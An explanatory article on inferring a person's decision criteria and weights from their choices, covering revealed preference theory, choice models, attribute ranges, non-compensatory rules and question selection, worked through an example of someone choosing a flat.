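# Inferring a person's decision criteria from their choices, and the gap between stated and revealed preferences

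## What it means to infer criteria from choices

Inferring criteria from choices means working out what a person cares about, and how much, from what they choose as well as what they say. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed methods for it. Recent systems use language models to state the result in plain sentences that the person can read and dispute.

Suppose a person looking for a flat tells a search service that rent matters most. The service shows her one flat that costs £1,200 a month and is 50 minutes from her office, and another that costs £1,350 and is 20 minutes away. She picks the more expensive one. It then shows her a flat at £1,100 with a 45-minute commute and one at £1,300 with a 20-minute commute, and she picks the more expensive one again.

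The flats are *options*, the things a person chooses among. Rent and length of commute are *attributes*, properties on which options differ. A *criterion* is a consideration the person uses to choose, stated over attributes, such as "a shorter commute is better" or "nothing above £1,400". Translating everyday speech into attributes already takes some interpretation. If she asks for somewhere "handy for work", she could mean few minutes door to door, no change of train, or a distance she can cycle. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which presents a system for turning such descriptions into computable attributes, calls language "soft" if it allows several defensible readings until someone specifies further.

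A *weight* is how much a one-unit difference in an attribute changes the attractiveness of an option. If she adds up advantages and disadvantages in the simplest way, then

attractiveness = −(a × monthly rent in pounds) − (b × commute in minutes)

where a and b are her weights. In the first choice she paid £150 more to save 30 minutes, so a minute off the commute is worth at least £5 a month to her. In the second she paid £200 to save 25 minutes, which raises the figure to at least £8.

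This does not yet contradict what she said. A weight is a rate per unit, but by "matters most" she may mean the difference across the whole market. If rents in her city differ by £1,000 and commutes by 40 minutes, then at £8 a minute the full range of commutes is worth £320 to her, so rent can still make the larger difference. She may also be following another *decision rule*, the procedure that turns several criteria into one choice and settles conflicts between them. She might rule out everything above £1,400 and then take the shortest commute. Both of her choices fit that rule too, and under it a £50 saving below the ceiling matters only when two commutes are equally long.

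Her remark about rent is a *stated preference*. Her *revealed preference* is what her choices imply she wants, given assumptions about how she chooses. The inference depends heavily on those assumptions. On the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an option counts as at least as good as another if the person chose it from some set that contained both. The same entry describes a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl, but takes the apple when the bowl also holds an orange. Good manners are the more likely explanation, but taken at face value, the guest's choices imply that the apple is both worse and better than nothing.

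To test an explanation, a researcher fits a model to some of the choices and uses it to predict the rest. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of those remaining choices that the model predicts correctly. If the flat-hunter makes twenty choices between pairs of flats, the service might estimate her weights from fifteen and predict the other five. Four correct predictions would give an accuracy of 80 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent on average.

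### Why a system would infer criteria at all

An agent acting for the flat-hunter needs a rule that covers flats she has never seen, and "rent matters most" does not give it one. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, found a similar gap in finance. They asked two AI agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to search the web and compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth, others to resilience. Of the 24 reports written under a stated priority, 21 focused on it. But where the growth reports ranked the companies, those from the OpenAI agent took account of risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while those from the Anthropic agent went by the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the priority meant. The study shows that one stated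 priority can lead to opposite answers that both appear to follow it, but with six runs per prompt and a single pair of companies, it cannot show how common this is.

She could write out a fuller rule, but trade-offs are hard to put into numbers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng note that it may be difficult to specify exactly how a driver should trade off different aims, whereas an expert can simply demonstrate how to drive.

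A system could also copy her past picks without forming any rule, but this works poorly when circumstances change. If she takes a job across town, the list of flats she once liked is of little use, while a value of £8 a minute still applies to the new commute. Ng and Stuart Russell made a similar argument for the *reward function*, a numerical score over states or actions that an observer assumes an agent is trying to raise. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, quotes them calling it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

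There is some evidence that people find their criteria by judging cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them define the criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift". Nine people is a small sample, but *iRULER* (2026) describes much the same thing among people revising texts, who found logical flaws in their own scoring rubrics when they saw the rubrics applied to samples.

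Judging cases is not always the easier task. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), 388 participants conveyed their preferences by various methods, and they reported less effort when a language model questioned them than when they wrote a prompt or labelled examples. Statements and examples can both be ambiguous. A reader who says she likes tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve her serve, and a few articles marked as interesting might still leave open whether she would enjoy satire about tennis. The case for using choices is therefore fairly modest. They bring up considerations that a person would not have thought to list, and they show how she settles conflicts that her general statements leave open.

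### The process in four steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Show options | Flats with known rents, commutes and other attributes | A record of what she picked, and from which set |
| Fit an explanation | That record, plus an assumed decision rule | Estimated weights or candidate criteria |
| Put it to the person | The explanation, in words she can judge | Her acceptance, edits, additions or rejections |
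| Use the corrected version | Her choices and her corrections together | Predictions, rankings or actions for new flats |

A *candidate criterion* is a criterion that a system proposes to explain a person's choices before the person has accepted it. For the flat-hunter, it might read: "You will pay about £8 more a month for each minute you save on the way to work." She might agree, or she might answer that she only wants to avoid changing trains.

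In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) inferred the preferences of about 900 people, half from choices between films and half from choices between actions in moral dilemmas. A language model had first named ten dimensions for each domain, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Each participant made twenty choices between two options. In two of the three experimental conditions, participants also saw the three dimensions on which the pair differed most, with a provisional reading of their taste on each. Some could keep or remove each reading, while others could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then estimated weights from the choices, pulling them towards the values that the corrections implied, and used the result to predict choices and write a profile of each person's preferences. The corrections improved prediction most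 when the system had few choices to learn from. With more choices, the estimates with and without corrections became about equally accurate.

The correction step can also add criteria that the system could not infer from its data. If the service records only rent and commute, it cannot discover that the flat-hunter avoids ground floors. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) studies Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from a set of texts. One participant saw "blood loss" among the criteria and added "age", having noticed that losing blood is more dangerous for children. People may also correct the evidence. Tempo, the system in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), infers a person's goals from their everyday computer use and lets them merge two goals, move an activity from one goal to another, or remove the activity.

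### Origins in economics, psychology and AI

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson criticised the theory of consumer demand in an article in *Economica*. Economists had by then stopped claiming to know by introspection how a person's utility, or satisfaction, behaves. Samuelson argued that their newer assumptions about how people trade one good for another were no easier to know that way. He proposed to start again from observed choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another cost no more, an observer can infer from the purchase alone that the shopper ranks the first above the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuelson's approach was highly influential, but most economists did not follow him in defining preference as choice alone. They use the approach to derive rankings from choices and to check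 whether the choices are consistent.

Psychologists in the 1950s had a different question, which was how experts combine pieces of information into a judgement. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, credits Brunswik in 1947 and Hammond in 1955 with suggesting multiple regression, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum that best fits a set of results. Hoffman wrote a clinician's judgement J as

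J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

where each X is a piece of information about the patient and each A a weight, chosen so that the sum tracks the clinician's judgements as closely as possible. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores apiece, and the best weighted sum correlated .948 with the ratings. Hoffman also set out "configurational" models, in which the meaning of one score can depend on another. These are decision rules of a different form from the plain sum.

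Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000, when Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning has since become the general name for inferring a reward function from behaviour over time. Ng and Russell recognised the main difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They also saw two uses for the method, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir similarly distinguished learning to act as the expert does from learning the rewards for their own sake, for example to find out what a person prefers.

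### Predicting, describing and endorsing

Someone who infers a person's criteria may want to predict that person's next choice, describe what drove the past ones, or find out what the person would endorse on reflection. These aims are easy to confuse because one set of fitted weights can seem to serve all three.

Prediction is the easiest to check, since accuracy on held-out choices measures it directly. But high accuracy is weak evidence that a model has identified the person's reasons. Flats near the office may also be in the liveliest part of town. If the flat-hunter wants to be near the cafés, a model based on commuting time will predict her choices well at first, but poorly if her office moves to the suburbs.

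Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had "discovered" the mental process. In his example, a judge's ratings fit the formula X + Y. They fit √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, because the two are equal for positive scores, so we could not tell from any set of ratings which calculation the judge performs. The word "paramorphic" in his title comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is a correct but incomplete description of either mineral.

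In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist said that he rated sociability by looking for patterns across test scores. A model built from his account correlated .88 with his ratings, and a plain weighted sum correlated .91. The psychologist may have been mistaken about his reasoning, or a weighted sum may be flexible enough to match ratings produced by a different kind of reasoning. The correlations cannot establish which explanation is correct, and Hoffman cautioned against generalising from a single judge.

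A person's choice may not always reflect criteria they already had. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that reasons have no weights beforehand and that people assign the weights in the course of deciding. If Nozick is right, the flat-hunter may have had no price for a minute of commuting before she compared the flats. The estimate of £8 would then summarise how she decided, but she would not have used it to decide.

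Criteria can meet both of the other aims without the person endorsing them. If the flat-hunter picked the closer flats because their photographs were better, a system that reported this would describe her choices correctly, but she might well reply that photographs should not count.

Conversely, people can approve of an account that predicts no better. Wojtowicz and colleagues had some participants choose films and let them keep or remove each reading. These corrections lowered held-out accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet participants clearly preferred the profile that used their corrections to the one that did not. On moral dilemmas, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.5 points. The film result needs some care, because the researchers tuned the models behind the accuracy figures afterwards, while participants judged profiles generated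 live with other settings. The preferred profile also drew on statements that participants had just approved, so some liking for it is unsurprising.

Approving a sentence on a screen is a weak form of endorsement. Philosophers have proposed a more demanding standard, which is the preferences a person would have if they were calm and fully informed and had deliberated thoroughly, without errors of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to determine what those preferences would be.

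Whether predicting a person's choices is enough depends on the use. A service that only sorts a list of flats can rely on prediction, since a bad guess just means the flat-hunter glances at a flat she doesn't want. Software that signs a lease for her needs criteria she would stand by. Accuracy on held-out choices is a poor test of those criteria, because she may want to take back some of those choices.

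## Estimating the weight of each criterion from choices

Putting a price on the flat-hunter's commute assumes that she has a stable ranking of flats. An observer can check this before estimating any weights. If she picks flat A over flat B, B over C, and then C over A, no fixed ranking fits all three choices, because she has rejected each flat once, including whichever one would rank first.

### Cycles and Afriat's theorem

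Some ranking fits all of a person's choices if and only if the choices contain no cycle of this kind, whatever the options are. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, credit the proof to Richter in 1966.

A ranking of the flats she has seen doesn't cover flats she hasn't seen. To rank those too, an observer needs a *utility function*, a formula that gives every possible option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows when such a function can explain a shopper's purchases. Like Samuelson, Afriat compared the basket a shopper bought with the others she could have afforded, and he treated a comparison as strict if the other basket was cheaper. He proved that if these comparisons contain no cycle with a strict step, some utility function explains every purchase. The function rises with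 the quantity of each good, has no sudden jumps, and is concave, which roughly means that extra quantities add less and less. Economists call the no-cycle condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

Without the assumption that more is better, an observer could explain any purchases by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all options.

The theorem also comes with a recipe. For each purchase t, the observer looks for a score u(t) and a positive number λ(t), the value of an extra pound at the time, such that for every other purchase s

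u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices)

Suppose tea costs £1 a pack and coffee £2, and a shopper spends £6 on four packs of tea and one of coffee. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £6 on one pack of tea and four of coffee. Each week the other basket would have cost £9, so she never chose one when her spending would have covered the other, and there is no cycle. If both λs are 1, the inequalities require only that the two scores differ by no more than 3. Her purchases therefore pass the test, but the observer can still score the tea basket higher, the coffee basket higher, or both the same. This is why Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends estimating a set of utility functions and considers a single best-fitting one not useful.

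Testing choices for cycles can mislead when goods are indivisible, as flats are. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit of a good at a price of 3 when another good costs 2, then buys the other good when the prices swap. She paid more than she had to each time, so her choices count as a cycle. But if she likes the goods equally and has no use for the change, she lost nothing either time. The test works if she can spend the change on something divisible, as people paying rent usually can.

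Few people pass the test perfectly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Each customer also divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, knowing that only one account would pay out. In the experiment, 28.2 per cent of customers had no cycles, compared with 15.5 per cent in the supermarket.

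To measure how far the others fell short, the researchers used Afriat's index. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen basket above everything more than 5 per cent cheaper. The averages were 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, so most people came close to consistency. But a person's score in one setting did not predict her score in the other. The researchers then compared each person's score with the scores she would have got if her spending shares had fallen at random across the same budgets. By this standard, 77 per cent of people did better than chance in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket. Supermarket prices may not vary in ways that would expose a cycle, in which case a high score there is poor evidence of stable preferences.

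### From inequalities to probabilities

The flat-hunter's earlier choices showed only that a minute off the commute is worth at least £8 a month to her. Suppose the service now shows her a flat at £1,100 with a 40-minute commute and one at £1,300 with a 30-minute commute, and she chooses the second. It then shows her one at £1,200 with a 40-minute commute and one at £1,500 with a 30-minute commute, and she chooses the first. She was willing to pay an extra £200 a month to save ten minutes, but not an extra £300. If she decides by adding up advantages and disadvantages, saving ten minutes is worth between £200 and £300 a month to her.

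Each choice constrains the weights, and software can search for weights that satisfy all the constraints at once. Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, did this for screen layouts. Their system, Arnauld, showed a user two versions of a control, such as a slider and a drop-down list. It recorded her choice as an inequality requiring the rejected version to score at least as badly as the chosen one, based on the weighted sum of each version's features. Because people contradict themselves, the solution could miss an inequality by some amount, called slack, at a penalty. The program looked for weights that met the inequalities by a wide margin with little slack.

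A *choice model* deals with contradictions differently. It is a formula for the probability that a person picks each option, given its attributes and her weights. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. In the version with attributes,

P(A over B) = s(w·(x_A − x_B)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Here x_A and x_B list the attributes of the two options, and w lists the weights. The dot product multiplies each difference in attributes by its weight and adds the results, which gives A's lead over B. The function s turns this lead into the probability that the person chooses A. A lead of 0 gives 0.50, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

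Suppose her weights are 0.4 for each £100 saved and 1.0 for each ten minutes saved. In the first choice, the closer flat gains 1.0 for the commute and loses 0.8 for the rent, so it leads by 0.2, and the probability that she picks it is s(0.2), or 0.55. In the second, the cheaper flat gains 1.2 for the rent and loses 1.0 for the commute, so the lead is again 0.2 and the probability again 0.55. These weights make each of her actual choices only slightly more likely than not.

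If we double the weights to 0.8 and 2.0, the leads double to 0.4 and each probability rises to 0.60. The price of ten minutes is still £250, because it depends only on the ratio of the weights. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* also define willingness to pay as a ratio of coefficients. So the ratio of the weights describes how she trades rent against time, and their overall size, or scale, describes how consistently her choices follow that trade-off.

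An analyst normally picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For any given weight on rent, the two choices above are jointly most probable when ten minutes count for 2.5 times as much as £100, halfway between the two limits. But the choices do not determine the scale of the weights. Multiplying the original weights by ten raises each probability to 0.88, and multiplying by a hundred raises it almost to 1. When a person's choices all agree with one another, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so the best-fitting weights are finite only if some choices are inconsistent. If she saw the first pair on twenty days and took the closer flat on eleven of them, the best-fitting lead would be 0.2.

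With few choices, researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did in their study of films and moral dilemmas. Their software also represented each option by 4,096 numbers, and twenty choices are far too few to estimate a weight for each number, so they estimated one for each of their ten named dimensions instead. Without some such restriction, every difference between two options counts as an equally plausible reason for the choice. In their example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably cares about small classes, but the choice would be equally good evidence that the student prefers names early in the alphabet. Weights are even harder to estimate when attributes rise and fall together, and the options the system shows can make estimation easier or harder.

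Someone can choose carefully and still have small estimated weights. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, point out that some people respond more than others to things the researcher has not recorded. If the flat-hunter cares a lot about daylight but the service records only rent and commute, her choices will look erratic and both estimated weights will be small, even if she chooses consistently. An analyst comparing two people should therefore compare the ratios of their weights. Hess and Train also criticise published claims to have measured differences in scale across people, because weights can be large together for other reasons. For example, someone who responds strongly to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond strongly to cheap loans for them, and the data cannot separate that pattern from a difference in scale.

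The formula extends to choices among more than two options. Each option's score is its weighted sum, and the probability of choosing it is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of e raised to each option's score. This is the conditional logit model of McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). With two options, it gives the same probabilities as the formula above.

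### Why "matters most" needs a range

Whether rent matters most to a renter across a whole market depends on how much the flats differ on each criterion. If her weights are 0.4 per £100 of rent and 1.0 per ten minutes of commuting, a £1,000 range of rents is worth 4.0 and a 20-minute range of commutes is worth 2.0, so rent matters more. If she widens her search to flats whose commutes differ by 60 minutes, the range of commutes is worth 6.0 and commuting matters more, even though her weights have not changed.

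Decision analysts rescale each attribute so that the worst level available scores 0 and the best scores 1. An attribute's importance weight is the value of going from worst to best, and therefore depends on the range available. The weights add up to 1. Rent's importance is 4.0/(4.0 + 2.0), or 67 per cent, in the first market and 40 per cent in the second. So if a flat-hunter says "rent matters most", a system cannot turn this into a price per minute without knowing what range of flats she had in mind.

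Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) relied on this in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, when they asked 336 people about flats. Rents ran from €600 to €1,500, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres, and distances to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. The researchers kept the last range narrow to make distance to the shops less important. Participants ranked three imaginary flats, each with one attribute at its best level and the others at their worst. The flat with the lowest rent came first for 85 per cent of them, and the flat nearest the shops for 3 per cent. Nobody saw a wider range of distances to the shops, so we can't tell how much the narrow range contributed to the low figure.

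Experiments that did vary an attribute's range suggest that people adjust its weight too little. In theory, halving the range should halve the attribute's weight relative to the others, at least if each unit is worth the same. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which people's direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. The weights did change when people judged the value of going from worst to best, or traded one attribute against another, but by less than they should have. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested.

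When people are asked for trade-offs, the estimated weights can depend on which attributes are compared. Sun and colleagues had participants adjust one attribute until two flats seemed equally good. The attribute of middle importance received an average weight of 0.27 when all the comparisons involved the person's most important attribute, and 0.33 when they all involved the least important. Sun and colleagues attributed this to anchoring, since each adjustment began at the worst level and people tended to stop too soon. Choices between fixed options avoid that particular starting point.

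### Rules that do not trade off

In a weighted sum, a low enough rent can make up for any commute. Under a *lexicographic* rule, a person ranks the attributes and chooses by the first, using the second only to break a tie. If commute ranks first, no saving in rent can make up for a longer one. In an example from *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024), a traveller prefers one airline to another and considers the time of the flight only if the airline is the same.

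Someone who chose a flat by a strictly lexicographic rule, with commuting time first, would pay any rent to save one minute. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) accepts that the rule is unreasonable for such small differences but argues that it has merit for larger ones.

She could also ignore small differences. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder and uses it to simulate decision makers. Suppose she picks the flat with the shorter commute, unless the commutes differ by five minutes or less, in which case she picks the one with the lower rent. Flat A is 20 minutes away at £1,400, flat B is 24 minutes away at £1,300, and flat C is 28 minutes away at £1,200. She picks B over A and C over B, because the commutes are close and the rents are lower. But she picks A over C, because the commutes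 differ by eight minutes. Her choices form a cycle, even though she followed the same rule throughout. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed that experimenters can produce consistent, predictable cycles. No fixed ranking fits choices that form a cycle, but the person making them may still have clear criteria.

In *elimination by aspects*, which Tversky proposed in 1972, a person removes options step by step. An article titled *Elimination by aspects* describes a traveller who drops every hotel with fewer than three stars, then cuts the list by distance from the beach, and then by guest reviews. In Tversky's formal model, the order is partly random. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) explains that the person picks an aspect with a probability proportional to its value to her, removes every option without it, and repeats until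 one option is left. Suppose one flat has only the aspect "under 30 minutes", with a value of 3, and another has only "under £1,300", with a value of 2. She takes the closer flat with probability 3/5. When no options share any aspects, the first aspect she picks determines her choice, and the model gives the same probabilities as conditional logit.

The flat-hunter's four choices so far fit a weighted sum, but they also fit a rule without trade-offs, in which the flat-hunter rules out any flat over £1,400 and picks the one with the shortest commute from the rest. The probabilities in the table use weights of 0.4 and 1.0.

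| Flats on offer | Her pick | Probability of that pick under the weighted sum | Why the £1,400 rule gives the same pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,200, 50 min; £1,350, 20 min | £1,350 | 0.92 | Both allowed, shorter commute |
| £1,100, 45 min; £1,300, 20 min | £1,300 | 0.85 | Both allowed, shorter commute |
| £1,100, 40 min; £1,300, 30 min | £1,300 | 0.55 | Both allowed, shorter commute |
| £1,200, 40 min; £1,500, 30 min | £1,200 | 0.55 | The other flat is above £1,400 |

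If she follows the £1,400 rule, she refused the £1,500 flat because it broke that rule, not because ten minutes were worth less than £300 to her. The estimate of £250 for ten minutes then does not describe how she chose.

A choice between a £1,000 flat 40 minutes away and a £1,350 flat 30 minutes away would help distinguish the £1,400 rule from the weighted sum. Under the rule, she takes the closer flat. Under the weighted sum, she takes the cheaper one with a probability of only 0.60, so a single answer would not settle which she uses.

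In some cases, no number of choices can show whether a person weighs criteria against each other or follows a strict order of priority. Suppose flats differ only in whether they have a lift, a balcony and a bath. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 then produce exactly the same picks as a strict order of priority, because a lift outweighs a balcony and a bath together.

### Conjoint analysis and UTA

Market researchers estimate weights with *conjoint analysis*. A respondent rates, ranks or chooses among complete product descriptions, each combining levels of several attributes. She never has to say how much any attribute matters. The analyst estimates a number for each level, called a part-worth, so that the sums of the products' part-worths match her answers as closely as possible.

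Suppose a study of flats uses rents of £1,000, £1,250 and £1,500, and one respondent's part-worths for them are 2.0, 1.0 and 0. Her part-worths for commutes of 20, 35 and 50 minutes are 3.0, 2.5 and 0. Cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 35 is worth 2.5 to her, but cutting it from 35 to 20 is worth only 0.5, a difference that a single weight per minute would hide.

Analysts commonly report an attribute's importance as the gap between its best and worst part-worths, divided by the sum of those gaps for all attributes. Here commuting gets 60 per cent and rent 40. If the study had left out the 50-minute flats, commuting's gap would have been 0.5 and its importance 20 per cent. Market researchers have found that adding two intermediate levels to an attribute can change its estimated importance about as much as tripling its range.

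*UTA*, from the French for "additive utilities", is a decision analysis method that Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982. The person ranks some or all of a set of reference options. The method then infers a value curve for each attribute using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints. According to *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016), the aim is to find one additive function compatible with the ranking, assuming such a function exists.

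The analyst represents the score for each attribute as a curve made of straight segments that join at a few chosen points. The curve may never fall as the attribute improves. The worst level of each attribute scores 0, and the scores of the best levels add up to 1. If the person ranks one option above another, the higher-ranked option must have the higher total score.

Suppose that another flat-hunter ranks four flats from best to worst:

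1. £1,000, 40 minutes
2. £1,200, 20 minutes
3. £1,200, 40 minutes
4. £1,000, 60 minutes

No single price per minute fits this ranking. He puts the first flat above the second, so he would not pay £200 more in rent to cut his commute from 40 minutes to 20, but he puts the third above the fourth, so he would pay it to cut his commute from 60 minutes to 40. UTA can fit both choices if the commuting curve bends at 40 minutes. For example, rents of £1,000 and £1,200 could score 0.35 and 0, and commutes of 20, 40 and 60 minutes could score 0.65, 0.50 and 0. The four flats then total 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, which matches his order. Scores of 0.40 for the lower rent and 0.60, 0.45 and 0 for the commutes give the same order, so his ranking does not determine the exact curves.

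Some rankings fit no set of curves, so UTA can give each reference option two error terms, one for how much the function overestimates the option and one for how much it underestimates it (*Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, 2025). The program minimizes the total error. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) notes that in a variant called UTASTAR, the curves can reflect the person's preferences if the total error is zero.

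If no additive function fits, *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) recommends explaining the conflict to the person, who can then revise some of the judgements. If the flat-hunter had ranked the third flat above the second, no curves could have matched his ranking, because the rents are the same and the third has the longer commute. He might have made a mistake, or the second flat might have a fault that the analyst did not record.

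## Choosing which options to show and which questions to ask

Suppose every flat near the flat-hunter's office is also quiet, and she keeps picking these flats. The service needs to determine whether she picks them for the shorter commute or for the quiet.

If every ten minutes off the commute comes with a drop of one point on a noise scale, only the sum of the two weights affects one flat's lead over another. A weight of 1.0 on ten minutes and 0 on a point of noise therefore gives the same probabilities for every pair of flats as 0 and 1.0, or 0.5 on each. Even a thousand choices could not show which of the three sets of weights is correct.

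To help tell whether she cares about the commute or noise, the service can offer her a pair in which the closer flat is noisier, such as one flat 20 minutes away on a main road and another 40 minutes away that is two points quieter. If she cares only about the commute, the closer flat leads by 2 and she picks it with probability 0.88. That probability falls to 0.12 if she cares only about noise, and is 0.50 if she weighs the two equally.

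In a real market, closeness and quiet are rarely perfectly correlated. If one nearby flat in twenty is noisy, the service can separate the weights a person gives to each using ordinary listings, but nearly all the evidence comes from choices that include a noisy nearby flat. The service could also describe an imaginary flat of that kind. Li and colleagues cite Tamkin and co-authors (2022), who used a pretrained model's uncertainty to find examples that show which of two correlated features matters to a user.

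### Expected information gain

A service can find useful pairs automatically by scoring each possible question on how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, credit this measure, called expected information gain, to Lindley in 1956. For a question with two possible answers,

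expected information gain = H(p) − average of H(p_c)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the overall probability that she picks flat A, and p_c is the probability that she picks it if candidate criterion c is correct. The average weights each criterion by its current probability. H measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a certain answer has none.

Suppose the service has two candidate criteria, "she wants a short commute" and "she wants quiet", and gives them equal probability. It also sets the chance that she picks against her own criterion at 10 per cent.

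| Flat A and flat B | Probability of A if she wants a short commute | Probability of A if she wants quiet | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is closer, B is quieter | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| A is both closer and quieter | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A and B are almost identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When A is closer and B is quieter, the two criteria favor different options. The overall probability that she chooses A is 0.50, so her answer has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing her criterion would still leave the service with H(0.10) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because she might choose by mistake. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. When A is both closer and quieter, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits whether or not the service knows her criterion, so the expected gain is zero.

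Her choice between almost identical flats also reveals nothing about her criteria, even though the service cannot predict it. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *BED-LLM* with a game of guessing a famous person. The player is very unsure whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but would be about as unsure after learning who the person was. They put the information gain from asking that question at 0.01 bits, compared with 0.80 bits for asking whether the person is European.

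If the flat-hunter picks the closer flat, the probability that she wants a short commute rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If she picks the closer flat again from another such pair, it rises to

(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.99

The second question has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, because by then the service can largely predict her answer. The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If the service repeated the same pair, she might remember her answer and repeat the mistake.

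The same measure can compare decision rules, such as the £1,400 rule and the weighted sum. This example assumes that the two are equally likely and that she breaks the £1,400 rule 10 per cent of the time. The earlier test pair, £1,000 and 40 minutes against £1,350 and 30 minutes, then yields about 0.21 bits. An £800 flat 40 minutes away and a £1,400 flat 38 minutes away would yield 0.53 bits, because she would take the cheaper flat with probability 0.90 under the weighted sum, but following the £1,400 rule would mean paying £600 more to save two minutes.

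### Why pairs cannot show which tastes go together

A service may also want to learn which tastes go together across its customers, so that it can suggest flats to someone new. It cannot learn this from many people if each of them makes only one choice between two options.

Suppose a town has two central flats, A and B, and a house in the suburbs. People's tastes for the three might be unrelated, with all six rankings equally common. Or they might be linked, so that half the town ranks both flats above the house and the other half ranks both below it, with A and B equally popular in each half.

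| Options on offer | Picks if tastes are unrelated | Picks if tastes are linked |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Half each | Half each |
| A and the house | Half each | Half each |
| B and the house | Half each | Half each |
| A, B and the house | A third each | A quarter for each flat, half for the house |

The difference appears only when someone chooses among all three options. The conditional logit model, fitted to the pairwise choices, would predict that each option has a one-third chance of being chosen in both cases.

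In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind for the correlated probit model. In this model, each person picks the option with the highest utility for them. Utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population, with averages μ and a table Σ that shows how much they vary and which ones rise and fall together. Adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option they pick, so the researchers fixed the zero point and the scale.

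They proved that for any such population with at least three options, infinitely many other combinations of μ and Σ give exactly the same probability for every pairwise choice. Rankings of three options, in contrast, determine μ and Σ uniquely. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With three options, the model has four unknowns once the zero point and scale are fixed, but the pairs supply only three probabilities. The six possible rankings supply five independent probabilities, since all six must add up to 1. The researchers also showed that a person need only name the best of three, because

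P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three)

The theorem concerns choices pooled without a record of who made which. If the service knows that the same person preferred A to the house and B to the house, it can detect the link from pairs alone. So the result does not mean that a service interviewing one flat-hunter must show her three flats at a time. The theorem also assumes that utilities are normally distributed. To estimate μ and Σ reliably, the researchers assumed that every ranking of any three options is reasonably common. The number of answers needed for these estimates grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

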